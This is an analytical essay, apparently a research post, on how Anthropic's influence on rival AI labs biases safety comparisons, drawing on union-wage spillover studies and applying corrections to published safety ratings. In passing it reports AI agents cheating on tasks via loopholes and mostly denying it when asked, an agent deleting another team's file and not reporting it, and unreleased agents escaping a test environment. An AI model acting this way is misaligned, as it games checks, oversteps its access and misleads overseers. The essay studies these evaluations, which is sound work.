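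If the British request prompted all three companies, it is a common cause, and the resemblance between their frameworks is no evidence that Anthropic influenced anyone. The Seoul commitments are harder to classify. By May 2024 the officials preparing them could consult three frameworks, and without those examples they might have settled for a vaguer pledge. If so, Anthropic influenced the later adopters through governments, and subtracting everything governments asked for would also remove some of Anthropic's influence. Anthropic wanted to influence governments as well as companies. A colleague who posted *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* wrote that Anthropic hoped companies and countries would "build off each others' ideas".

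OpenAI has preferred to credit governments. In May 2024 it described the Seoul commitments as matching steps it had already taken, and *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), which it wrote for a summit in Paris, presents its safety work as progress on promises made at earlier summits. But a company gains more by saying it kept its promises to governments than by saying it copied a competitor, so OpenAI's silence about Anthropic is only weak evidence that Anthropic didn't influence it.

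Anthropic's example may also have changed the timing more than the outcome. Suppose a framework adds 6 points to OpenAI's care score, and OpenAI, which published its framework in December 2023, would have waited until the Paris summit in February 2025 without Anthropic. Then n would have been 6 for about 14 months and zero since. Anthropic would deserve credit for those months, but its influence would not distort a comparison made today. The distortion would last only if OpenAI's present framework were stronger than it would have been without Anthropic.

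### Laws that require frameworks

Legislation could make the effect last. Anthropic points to California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, which all call for frontier developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Williams and Freund, who don't work for Anthropic, agree that the companies' frameworks were a foundation for these rules. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that most of the regulation then passed or in prospect borrowed heavily from the practices and even the language of such frameworks.

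A law also applies to companies that would never have followed a competitor's example, so this route could produce a larger n than direct imitation. But the laws mainly adopted the requirement to have a framework. In his 2026 retrospective, Karnofsky wrote that no government had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause under set conditions. Anthropic complained that government action had been slow and that safety had made little headway in Washington.

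It is also unclear how much the lawmakers needed Anthropic in particular. By 2025 they could have worked from OpenAI's framework, Google DeepMind's, or METR's proposal. If any of these would have served as well, the laws would look much the same without Anthropic. But Anthropic deserves part of the credit for what every developer now has to do if its early example is why there were several frameworks to choose from.

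### Did testing, safeguards or releases change?

Following a framework takes much more work than writing one, which a small team can do. Karnofsky's account of Anthropic illustrates this, and also shows that a framework can change a company. He believes Anthropic's policy made its models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons than they would otherwise have been. The protection relies on classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic had to build them into its products, keep them cheap to run, handle complaints from customers they wrongly blocked, decide who could have an exemption, and get the partners who sell its models to run the same filters. Its security team also got more staff after saying it could not meet the policy without them.

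All of this made Anthropic more careful, so it counts toward Anthropic's own score, not toward n. By comparison, a rival that has copied only the document has done little.

Anthropic says some other companies, which it doesn't name, have since built classifiers like its own against biological weapons. These filters are expensive to build and annoy some customers, so a company that copied them would have changed its practice, which makes this the best candidate for a substantial n. But OpenAI had its own reason to build them. Under its 2023 framework, it could not release a model whose risk stayed above "medium" after safeguards, so it would have needed something similar once its models became good enough at biology.

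OpenAI was testing for dangerous capabilities before Anthropic's policy existed. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, it had outside experts check whether the model could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and let ARC test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. OpenAI and Microsoft also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level and reviewed GPT-4 first. OpenAI told the British government that this board had some of the features discussed in connection with responsible scaling policies. Outsiders can't tell how strict the board was. One criticism on the page of *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a 2024 Effective Altruism Forum post, is that Microsoft had shared neither the board's thresholds nor any details of its reviews.

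Having a framework also did not stop OpenAI from cutting its testing. The framework had been in force for 16 months by April 2025, when evaluators complained that they had only days to test new models.

Google DeepMind copied the structure with looser commitments. If a model passes the warning tests before its safeguards are ready, the company may stop development or deployment, or it may "implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. According to a summary of the Effective Altruism Forum post, the framework lacks firm commitments compared with other labs' frameworks.

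Anthropic also concedes that one of its methods for changing rivals' behavior mostly failed. It had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer show that the risk is low. A large laboratory trial has not shown that the risk is high either. Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution, but admits that its uncertainty gave others little reason to follow.

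### Influence toward weaker commitments

Rivals can also copy Anthropic when it weakens its commitments, which would reduce n. Williams and Freund feared this when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from February 2026 or later. The first version included a promise to pause that the latest lacks, so what a rival copies depends on which version it uses as a model.

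Karnofsky argues that a company with little interest in safety would abandon a promise to pause as soon as keeping it became a disadvantage, so the promise does almost nothing in the meantime.

This defense also weakens Anthropic's own claim. If rivals' promises to pause never restrained them, dropping those promises did little harm, but Anthropic also did little good by inspiring them. Anyone who credits Anthropic with the spread of those promises should also blame it for their disappearance, to the extent that it caused each.

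The Future of Life Institute found weaker pause pledges at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but this doesn't establish that these companies were following Anthropic. Some of the loosening came before Anthropic's big revision. OpenAI adopted its clause about competitors ten months earlier, in April 2025, though that was six months after Anthropic had adopted a similar clause. People use the same kind of evidence, the order of events and the resemblance between policies, to credit Anthropic with OpenAI's framework, so anyone who accepts it for the framework has to accept it for the clause too.

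Since February 2026 at least one rival has also become stricter. Anthropic's new policy extended its risk reports to some models that it uses only internally, and Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. According to an Anthropic footnote described in InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese news article, OpenAI began assessing the risks of training and using its own models internally that summer. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic, but its unreleased agents escaped from a test environment in July, which would have been enough reason to start the assessments without Anthropic's example.

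### The pacing proposals of late 2026

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which urged restraint in developing the most advanced systems. Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the essay, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Three days after it appeared, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. By his account, the talks began before Amodei published, although the sequence of public events can look like a rival responding to Anthropic's advocacy within days.

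The order of events in November is just as hard to interpret. InfoQ gives the following sequence.

- On November 18 OpenAI described its safety rules for models from training to release. It keeps frontier models in training off the open internet and has a central control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds.
- On November 22 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies measure progress by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. They would agree not to pass certain levels until their monitoring and security had reached set milestones.
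- On November 30 Amodei published the second part of his essay. He announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. He also said that for 14 days after finishing any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research meant to make later models more capable.
- A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human ability, which would rise as safety methods improve. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold.

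InfoQ describes the last of these as a response to Amodei's earlier arguments, but Pachocki had put forward its main idea eight days before. Altman and Brockman could hardly have worked out their position in the few hours after Amodei's essay appeared. The September essay may have prompted all of this. The private talks may have prompted it instead, in which case the dates of the public statements don't show who persuaded whom.

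The two companies also shared some worries. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days because he fears each new model will immediately start to improve the next. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a cluster of fundamental advances in how companies train models as early as 2027. OpenAI would have had that concern, and its agents would have escaped, even if Anthropic had never existed.

Without Anthropic, though, OpenAI would have had one fewer competitor willing to accept limits. If OpenAI would slow down only when its closest rival did the same, having such a competitor could raise n even if OpenAI copied nothing. If, as Karnofsky believes, many developers have no wish to slow down, the effect would be small for most of the industry.

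Some of the influence may have gone from OpenAI to Anthropic. In its footnote, Anthropic credited OpenAI with starting internal risk assessments in the summer, and Amodei now wants the law to require such assessments of every frontier company. If Anthropic improves its practice because of OpenAI's example, its care score will rise, and a comparison will count the improvement as an effect of Anthropic's mission.

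Anthropic has at least made sacrifices to back its proposals. Besides delaying the training run, it has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security, and plans to move more than a hundred others. OpenAI had held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet safety requirements. A framework should produce release decisions like this one, but no evidence links it to Anthropic.

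InfoQ reports that many readers dismissed both companies' proposals as a show. David Sacks, a former White House official for AI, said that model legislation from Anthropic would burden small companies with costs that only large ones can afford, because it would define a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what today's leading models use. Sacks opposes this kind of regulation, so his account is partisan. If he is right, though, such a law might work partly by driving out smaller rivals. The industry's average care could then rise without any rival becoming more careful, and n would be no larger.

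If OpenAI or Google DeepMind adopted a waiting period like Anthropic's, that would be better evidence. The measure is specific and burdensome, and Anthropic announced it first, so imitation would be easier to recognize than it was with the frameworks.

### How large the norm effect is for each rival

For OpenAI, n is probably above zero but small. Anthropic's example may have hastened OpenAI's framework and influenced its form, but OpenAI was already testing for dangerous capabilities, had already made voluntary commitments, and was hearing about the same idea from the British government. If the framework is worth 6 points, as assumed earlier, and there is a one in three chance that OpenAI would have nothing comparable today without Anthropic, the framework adds an expected 2 points to n. That figure should be lower if the framework rarely changes what OpenAI does. Classifiers against biological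 weapons could add more, if OpenAI is among the companies that followed Anthropic in building them.

Google DeepMind's acknowledgment makes it nearly certain that Anthropic had some influence on its framework. But Google DeepMind waited eight months, published four days before the Seoul commitments and left itself more room to continue development, so Anthropic may have affected its conduct no more than it affected OpenAI's. Anthropic's influence on the companies that wrote frameworks after Seoul was less direct. There is no evidence that the frameworks had any effect as a norm on signatories that have published nothing.

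The laws are the main reason to think n could be larger than this. They apply to all the big developers in their territory, so even a modest share of the credit for them would add something to every rival's score. But so far they mostly require companies to write down and publish how they manage risk. Unless this leads to better tests and stronger safeguards, the evidence supports at most a few points per rival, and any weakening that Anthropic's 2026 revision encouraged would reduce that figure.

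## Union wages and other cases where both biases have been measured

Anthropic seems to have had only small effects on its rivals, good or bad, and most of the evidence is dates and testimony. Labor economists have faced a problem with the same structure since at least the 1960s in measuring how much unions raise pay, and they have wage records for many thousands of people. The obvious measure is the union wage gap, the difference in pay between union members and similar nonunion workers, but unions also affect what nonunion workers earn.

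Suppose union members earn $30 an hour and similar nonunion workers earn $25. If nonunion employers pay $2 extra to discourage their staff from forming a union, nonunion workers would have earned $23 without unions, and the $5 gap understates the union effect by $2. Economists call this a threat effect. But high union pay may also cause some members to lose their jobs. If these people compete for nonunion work and push pay there down by $2, which economists call crowding, nonunion workers would otherwise have earned $27, and the gap overstates the union effect by $2. In a comparison of AI labs, the threat effect corresponds to the norm effect, n, and crowding to the racing effect, r.

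Both ideas have long had supporters. Neumark and Wachter (1995), in *Union Effects on Nonunion Wages*, cite Milton Friedman's 1951 argument that a raise won by a union tends to lower other workers' wages, as well as surveys in which nonunion employers said that wanting to avoid a union strongly influenced what they paid. Textbooks still disagreed around 1990 about which effect was larger.

### Opposite results for industries and cities

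Earlier researchers had mostly compared industries at a single date and found that nonunion workers earned more where unions were strong. A threat effect could explain this, but so could unions' tendency to organize industries that can afford high wages. The three big American carmakers, for example, paid well before they had unions.

Neumark and Wachter avoided this problem by following the same industries from 1973 to 1989. For each year they estimated how much more or less an industry's nonunion workers earned than similar workers in other industries, then checked how this gap changed as union membership changed. The relationship reversed. When the share of an industry's workers in unions fell by 14 percentage points, the average decline over the period, its nonunion pay rose by about 2.4% relative to pay in other industries, so crowding seemed to outweigh the threat effect.

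The same method gave the opposite result for 44 metropolitan areas. When union membership in a city fell by 15 percentage points, nonunion pay fell by about 1.5%, as expected if employers had less reason to fear unions. Neumark and Wachter call this finding somewhat fragile because the estimates were no longer statistically significant when they used changes over one year or five years.

If these relationships hold down to zero membership, nonunion pay is about 4% lower than it would be without unions in an industry with 25% membership, and about 2.5% higher in a city with 25% membership. Comparing union with nonunion pay would therefore overstate unions' effect on their members' pay within the industry and understate it within the city.

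People who lose their jobs change industry more often than they move, so one might have expected more crowding in cities. About half of the displaced workers who had found new jobs by 1988 had changed industry, while only about a fifth had moved to a new city or county. But Neumark and Wachter suggest that the threat is also stronger within a city, where a local union that organizes one service business may alarm other service employers.

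Both results can be true, but neither shows the direction of the bias for the whole country. Neumark and Wachter compared industries with one another and cities with one another, after removing anything that affected all of them in a given year. If unions had raised or lowered nonunion pay by the same percentage everywhere, this method would have missed it. A similar study of AI companies would also miss any effect Anthropic had on all its rivals equally.

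Unions could also lower nonunion pay in ways other than crowding. If higher union pay leads a unionized factory to produce less, a nonunion supplier that depends on the factory needs fewer workers and can pay them less. Neumark and Wachter (1992), in *Union Threat Effects and Nonunion Industry Wage Differentials*, call this the complements model and show how nonunion employment helps distinguish the explanations.

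| When union pay rises | Nonunion pay | Nonunion jobs | Union wage gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat effect | Rises | Fall | Too small |
| Crowding | Falls | Rise | Too large |
| Complements | Falls | Fall | Too large |

In that earlier work, both nonunion pay and nonunion employment fell when unions were stronger, which fits the complements model best. In 1995 they added evidence from different occupations. When more blue-collar workers in an industry belonged to unions, its nonunion managers and professionals earned less. Crowding can hardly explain this, since only 7% of displaced blue-collar workers who found new jobs became managers or professionals. Under either explanation, the gap between union and nonunion pay overstates how much unions raise their members' pay, so economists can know the direction of the bias without knowing its cause.

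A harder problem is that union membership can fall for reasons that also affect nonunion pay. If a city's factories lose customers, union members lose their jobs and nonunion employers have less reason to pay well. Membership and nonunion pay then fall together even if unions have no influence on nonunion employers. This could explain some of the apparent threat effect in cities.

### Changes in union power that had outside causes

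Farber (2003), in *Nonunion Wage Rates and the Threat of Unionization*, looked for cases in which unions had become weaker for some other reason. Idaho and Oklahoma had introduced right-to-work laws, which let people in a unionized workplace refuse to pay union fees. Nonunion pay fell significantly in only one of the two states. The evidence of a threat effect was stronger in industries where the government had removed regulation that unions relied on. But deregulation can also bring in new competitors, which might have lowered pay without any change in the unions.

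Farber also measured the threat by estimating how likely each worker was to belong to a union. This measure had almost no relationship with nonunion pay or the union wage gap. So even with decades of wage data, the answer depended on the method. Researchers who use right-to-work laws also have few cases to study. Fortin, Lemieux and Lloyd had five states in *Right-to-Work Laws, Unionization, and Wage Setting* (2022).

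### The decline of American unions after 1980

Green, Sand and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Unions on Non-Union Wage Setting*, used wages from 93 areas and about 50 industries to study the decline of unions between 1980 and 2010. Besides the threat effect, they included a bargaining effect, in which nonunion workers can ask for more because they could leave for a well-paid union job, even if their own employer is in no danger of being unionized. Amodei's account of recruits who turn down other AI companies because of Anthropic's safety practices relies on similar pressure.

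To separate the decline of unions from local economic trouble, they predicted the change in each area's jobs using the industries it had at the start of a decade and those industries' national growth. This works only if an area's initial mix of industries is unrelated to later changes in its productivity. A statistical test showed no sign that this assumption was wrong.

Average real pay fell by about 16% over the 30 years, after adjusting for changes in who was working. Green and colleagues attribute a third of this fall, about 5.5 points, to the decline of unions. The shift of workers from union to nonunion jobs accounts for 2 points, changes in the union wage premium (their term for the wage gap) account for 1.1, and lower pay in nonunion jobs accounts for the other 2.4. They also attribute part of the change in the premium to threat and bargaining effects, which brings the share due to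 spillovers to about half. Ignoring the effect on nonunion pay would have reduced the estimate from 5.5 points to 3.1.

Most of the spillover came through bargaining. In 1980 a nonunion worker had about a 24% chance of being in a union job a year later, but by 2010 the chance had fallen to 7%. The threat effect contributed only about half a point, because few nonunion employers faced a successful union drive even in 1980.

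Feedback made the effect larger. If other jobs improved by $1, nonunion workers could bargain for about 71 cents more. Their raise would improve the alternatives of workers elsewhere, who could then ask for more too. In total, nonunion pay would rise by 0.71/(1 − 0.71), or about $2.45.

Unions lost members fastest in the 1980s, yet the union wage premium rose. Green and colleagues attribute this to the falling threat of unionization. Employers who no longer feared a union could stop paying extra to avoid one, so nonunion pay fell faster than union pay. Anyone judging unions by the wage gap alone would have thought they were becoming more effective. A safety-motivated lab's lead could likewise grow because its rivals had stopped following its example.

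This supports the view that the measured union wage gap is too small, but it doesn't refute Neumark and Wachter's result for industries. Green and colleagues compared the same industry in different cities, so they would have missed crowding that lowered nonunion pay throughout an industry. They did check for one opposing effect, in which expensive union labor leads firms to offer fewer jobs, weakening the local job market. Their main estimate controls for local employment, which could hide this effect, but removing the control hardly changed the result.

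The spillover also varied between groups, lowering average pay by about 6% for older men with little education but by only 0.1% for older men with more. A single estimate of the bias would have been badly wrong for both groups, and a single correction for all of Anthropic's rivals could likewise be wrong for both OpenAI and Mistral.

### Nearby and distant places

When a government programme targets particular places, it is easier to find comparison areas that the programme has hardly affected. Butts uses this to explain a dispute about Empowerment Zones, poor areas of the United States where businesses receive tax incentives. Busso and colleagues compared the zones with areas that had applied and been rejected, most of which were far away, and found large reductions in poverty. Neumark and Kolko compared them with areas within 1,000 feet of a zone and found almost no effect. If the zones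 also helped nearby areas, Neumark and Kolko's comparison would have hidden much of the benefit.

The explanation is plausible, but the two studies differ in more than distance. Neumark and Kolko's *Do Enterprise Zones Create Jobs?* evaluated California's enterprise zones rather than the federal programme, and measured employment rather than poverty. It also didn't rely only on close neighbors. Some of the comparison businesses were in areas that joined the zones later, according to UC Irvine's *California’s Enterprise Zone Program ineffective at creating new jobs, study finds* (2009). The California programme may simply have worked less well.

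Butts's analysis of the Tennessee Valley Authority is better evidence because it evaluates one programme using different comparisons. From 1934 the Authority built dams and supplied cheap electricity, which helped factories and drew workers away from farms. In a simple comparison with other counties, the Authority appears to have reduced farm employment by 5.1% per decade and raised factory employment by 5.6% per decade from 1940 to 2000. But it also reduced employment in counties within 50 miles, by 3.7% per decade on farms and 2% per decade in factories.

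When Butts allowed for spillovers up to 200 miles away, the estimated loss of farm jobs grew to 7.4% per decade and the gain in factory jobs shrank to 3.5%. The simple comparison, which used the same neighbors for both estimates, had understated the farm losses and overstated the factory gains. The corrected factory estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

The same could happen with AI labs. A rival might copy Anthropic's risk reports while shortening its own tests to compete with Claude. Comparing the two labs' reporting would then understate Anthropic's distinctiveness, and comparing their testing would exaggerate it.

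### A bank that cut its lending

During the financial crisis, the German bank Commerzbank sharply reduced its lending. An earlier study by Huber found that this led firms fully dependent on the bank to cut employment by 2 to 3 percentage points more than other firms. In a county with average dependence on the bank, weaker local demand reduced employment at all firms by another 3 points.

Berg, Reisinger and Streitz (2020), in *Spillover Effects in Empirical Corporate Finance*, reproduced these results and then dropped the assumption that weaker demand had hurt all firms equally. Firms that depended on Commerzbank were already short of credit and couldn't have expanded even if demand had held up, so losing customers did them little further harm, but it did hurt firms that could still borrow. Allowing for this difference, they estimated the direct effect of losing credit at 5.5 percentage points,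 about twice the earlier estimate.

The harm could have looked so small because the bank had also harmed the firms used for comparison. In rounded figures, if a firm that lost its credit cut 5.5% of its jobs, and a neighboring firm cut 3% because its customers were spending less, the difference between them would be only 2.5 percentage points.

Berg and colleagues also show that ignoring spillovers can give the wrong sign, even when treatment is assigned at random. Suppose a loan scheme raises sales by 2 points at each firm that joins, but lowers sales at every firm in a town by 1 point for each tenth of the town's firms that join. Two towns have ten firms each. In one town eight firms join, and sales fall by 6 points at those firms and by 8 points at the other two. In the other town two firms join, and their sales don't change, while sales at the other eight fall by 2 points.

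In each town, joining leaves a firm 2 points better off than its neighbors. But across both towns, members lose 4.8 points on average and other firms lose 3.2, so the scheme seems to reduce its members' sales by 1.6 points. This happens because most members are in the town where the scheme reduced sales more.

Comparing firms only with others in the same town would remove the bias in this example, but it can increase the bias when spillovers affect members and nonmembers differently, as in the German case. Economists often overlook spillovers. Berg and colleagues found 103 papers in leading economics and finance journals in 2017 that compared changes in a treated and an untreated group, and only 22 discussed them.

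### Job-placement help that displaced other jobseekers

The clearest example of a flattering bias comes from an experiment in France. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) studied a programme that helped young, educated jobseekers find work. After eight months, unemployed people who were offered help were more likely to have a stable job than those who weren't. But the gains didn't last, and some came at the expense of other jobseekers, especially where jobs were scarce, so the programme did very little good overall.

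A made-up example shows how a comparison could hide this. Suppose a programme helps 100 of a town's 200 jobseekers. Five more of them find work as a result, but 3 of those 5 take jobs that would have gone to the other 100. The helped group then does better than the other by 8 jobs, although it gained only 5 and the town gained only 2. The programme looks better because it kept 3 other people out of work.

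Crépon and colleagues designed their experiment to detect displacement. They grouped jobseekers into 235 local labor markets and randomly assigned the share in each market who would be offered help: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The 0% markets showed how jobseekers did when nobody nearby had received help. If jobseekers without help did worse in the other markets, the difference was due to displacement.

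### What frontier AI labs lack

In all these cases, researchers learned the direction of the bias by measuring how the comparison group itself had changed.

| Case | What the researchers compared | Effect on the comparison group | Simple comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unions, by industry | Industries over 16 years | Lower pay | Overstates the union effect |
| Unions, by city | 44 metropolitan areas | Higher pay | Understates it |
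| Unions, 1980–2010 | 93 areas and about 50 industries | Higher pay | Understates it |
| Tennessee Valley farms | Counties at different distances | Fewer jobs | Understates the loss |
| Tennessee Valley factories | Counties at different distances | Fewer jobs | Overstates the gain |
| German bank | Firms in counties with different exposure | Fewer jobs | Understates the harm |
| French job-placement help | 235 labor markets | Fewer jobs | Overstates the benefit |

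The researchers had many places, industries or firms to compare, but the Future of Life Institute graded only nine AI companies, all competing in much the same market. Even if each company's conduct were known exactly, one unusual company could reverse the result. Farber had excellent wage data, but with only two right-to-work states, he could not easily tell a general effect from something peculiar to one of them.

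Some AI companies are more exposed to Anthropic than others. OpenAI, for example, competes with it for customers and staff far more than Mistral does. But nobody assigned that exposure at random, and OpenAI also differs from Mistral in size, country and products. Comparing companies with different exposure can therefore mislead, as it did with industries, where the relationship between unions and nonunion pay reversed once Neumark and Wachter followed industries over time. Following AI companies over time would help less, because their models have become far more capable and companies now have much more to be careful about.

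Union researchers could also separate the effects of industry from those of city, because a city has many industries that are also present in other cities. For AI labs, racing probably works mostly through competing products, while norms spread mostly through shared staff and regulators. One could separate these influences by comparing companies that competed with Anthropic only for customers with companies that competed only for staff. But the main frontier companies compete for both, so the two influences occur together.

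An unaffected comparator is even harder to find. *Three's a crowd* (2026) describes a study of a special economic zone in the Italian region of Campania. Nearby towns might have lost workers to the zone or gained business from it, so the researchers compared it with places in Sicily that the government had designated as a zone but where the scheme had not yet started. The nearest equivalent for Anthropic would be OpenAI before 2021, but OpenAI then sold much weaker technology and employed Anthropic's future founders.

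Anthropic also began to influence different rivals at different times. Butts warns that in such cases the usual statistical methods can give some comparisons negative weight. Then, even if all the spillovers have the same sign, we can't infer the sign of the bias from it.

Care at AI labs also has no measure equivalent to wages. Economists can measure pay the same way at every employer and in every decade, but a care score has to combine testing, security, release decisions and much else, and people disagree about how to weigh them. A rival that started reporting more and testing less would count as more careful under some weightings and less careful under others.

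Observers of AI labs have testimony from insiders, but the union case shows why it may not settle which way their comparisons are biased. Nonunion employers said that they raised pay to avoid unions, and they were probably telling the truth. Neumark and Wachter still found that nonunion pay fell when unions grew stronger in an industry. An employer that knows why it gave a raise may not know that it could hire people for less because a unionized firm had laid them off.

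## What the correction does to published ratings and verdicts

Nobody has measured r or n for an AI lab the way economists have measured the effect of unions on nonunion pay. But published ratings show the observed gap, which differs from the clean gap by r − n. One can therefore calculate how large r − n would have to be to erase a lab's lead, then ask whether the lab could have changed its rival that much.

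### Three recent ratings

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is the broadest of the published ratings. Institute staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, up to June 3, and gave it to seven reviewers. Reviewers graded the domains they knew about and weighted the indicators within each domain as they saw fit. The Institute averaged the grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. It keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's 0.38-point lead over OpenAI would hold with different reviewers.

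Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models for safety, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a much narrower rating of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, where cheating means exploiting a loophole to get a good score instead of doing the job. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

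Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 such scenarios and reported the average share of runs in which each model cheated. It keeps the test items private so they stay out of training data. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The rates are imprecise. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also averaged 4.1%, Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

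Testers at the UK AI Security Institute had found the opposite order for OpenAI and Anthropic in July. They ran five of the companies' models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks, in which a model must find a hidden string of characters without attacking other systems or looking up the answer. 茄子 (2026) reports in *最新安全评估报告：GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊* that OpenAI's models cheated in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs and Anthropic's in 7.8% to 9.1%. Most of the models wouldn't admit to cheating when asked, according to Constantin (2026) in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The two tests used different tasks and models, so the change of order doesn't show that OpenAI overtook Anthropic between July and December.

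All three ratings use fixed standards, since a cheating rate is a count and the Institute's reviewers didn't grade companies relative to one another. Only a company's rank depends on the others. Meta, for example, rose from sixth to fourth in the July index partly because xAI fell from fourth to seventh. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) presents its results mainly as a ranking, with one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI well ahead of two others, but it ranks the models by the estimated cost of breaking their safeguards.

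A lab can still influence a fixed standard. Four of the 37 indicators concern safety frameworks, which Anthropic did more than any other company to popularize. The reviewers also saw a summary of the requirements of California's SB 53, which Anthropic helped pass. Standards that draw on Anthropic's own practices probably suit it.

Reviewers can also lower a lab's grade for its effect on other labs. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat on its safety framework had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If that judgment lowered Anthropic's grade, the 2.66 already reflects some of Anthropic's influence on its rivals, and subtracting that influence from the gap would count it twice.

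These are minor problems for Anthropic's own grade. The gap between its grade and OpenAI's has a bigger problem, because OpenAI's 2.28 includes any effect Anthropic had on OpenAI, and changing the standard can't remove that effect.

### How large r − n would have to be

Anthropic's lead over a rival disappears when r − n equals the observed gap, because the rival would then have scored as well as Anthropic if Anthropic had never existed. The table lists that value for five rivals in the Future of Life Institute's index, where scores run from 0 to 4.3. The last column applies a stricter test and shows the value of r − n above which Anthropic's total influence is negative. It assumes that Anthropic and the rival make up the whole industry, that Anthropic accounts for 30% of the activity, and that an ordinary company would otherwise have taken Anthropic's place.

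| Rival | Rival's score | r − n that erases Anthropic's lead | As a share of the scale | r − n that makes total influence negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 0.38 | 9% | 0.11 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 0.65 | 15% | 0.20 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.34 | 31% | 0.40 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 2.01 | 47% | 0.60 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 2.33 | 54% | 0.70 |

OpenAI's break-even point of 0.38 points is about one step on the grading scale, such as from C+ to B-. xAI's is five times as large, and there is hardly any evidence that Anthropic affected xAI. So the correction matters most for OpenAI, the closest rival and the one Anthropic has probably influenced most.

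A correction too small to matter much to a company's score can still change its letter grade. A C+ starts at 2.3, and OpenAI missed it by 0.02. If Anthropic's net effect on OpenAI was to lower its score by 0.02, the two companies would otherwise have had the same grade. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous index, in December 2025, and spent the following months trying to catch up with Anthropic's coding tools. But the Institute also added two indicators and a new reviewer in that time, and those changes could also have caused the drop in grade.

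The domain scores make it harder to believe that racing explains the whole lead. Shorter safety tests should lower a company's grade for Risk Assessment. The overall score averages six domains, so OpenAI would have had to lose 2.28 points in that domain to lose 0.38 overall. It got a C+ there, which is at least 2.3, so without Anthropic it would have needed about 4.6, more than an A+. If the loss were split equally between Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks, OpenAI would otherwise have earned at least a B+ in both. The reviewers gave only one B+ in the index, to Anthropic for sharing information.

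OpenAI actually leads Anthropic in Risk Assessment. Anthropic's overall lead comes mostly from three other domains:

- Governance and Accountability, where it has a B and OpenAI a C
- Information Sharing, a B+ against a B-
- Current Harms, a B- against a C

Competition with Claude could have affected some of this, perhaps by making OpenAI more secretive, but it is hard to see how competition would have weakened a whistleblowing policy. Both companies got a D+ in Existential Safety, the domain closest to Anthropic's mission, so there is hardly a lead to correct there. One reviewer complained that companies were "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when they differ only marginally on the largest risks.

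Smaller effects would change the lead without erasing it. Suppose Anthropic lowered OpenAI's care by 5 points out of 100 through racing and raised it by 2 through its example. The net loss of 3 points equals 0.13 on the index's scale, so Anthropic's clean lead would be 0.25 instead of 0.38. If the sizes of the two effects were swapped, the clean lead would be 0.51. The last column of the table is more sensitive. A net racing effect of 0.11, or about 3 points out of 100, would make Anthropic's influence harmful even though Anthropic would still have a clean lead over OpenAI.

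The results are more extreme in Gray Swan's data. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 3.3 percentage points more often than GPT-6.2 Astra, so Anthropic has no lead over OpenAI. Correcting for contamination would put Anthropic ahead only if Astra would have cheated in more than 4.1% of runs without Anthropic's influence. Fable's lead over Grok 4.7 is 46.8 points. The correction would erase it only if xAI would have built a model that cheated about a twelfth as often as Grok 4.7 without Anthropic's influence, and nothing known about xAI makes that believable.

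The choice of model matters as much as the choice of company. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, which gives a break-even point of 3.9 points, while the break-even point for Gemini 3.8 Flash is 58.7 points. Anthropic's influence on Google can hardly have differed that much between two models released in the same year.

### Which effect is likelier to dominate on each criterion

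The judgments that follow, on policies, testing, release timing, model behavior and lobbying, are inferences, and some are little better than guesses.

For published policies, the norm effect probably dominates, so a comparison makes Anthropic look less distinctive than it is. Five of the nine companies in the index have a safety framework, and Anthropic's framework gets a B-, only one step above OpenAI's C+. Imitation probably explains some of that closeness. Promises to pause may be an exception, because some now depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic's retreat led any rival to weaken its promises, that part of the comparison makes Anthropic look better than it should.

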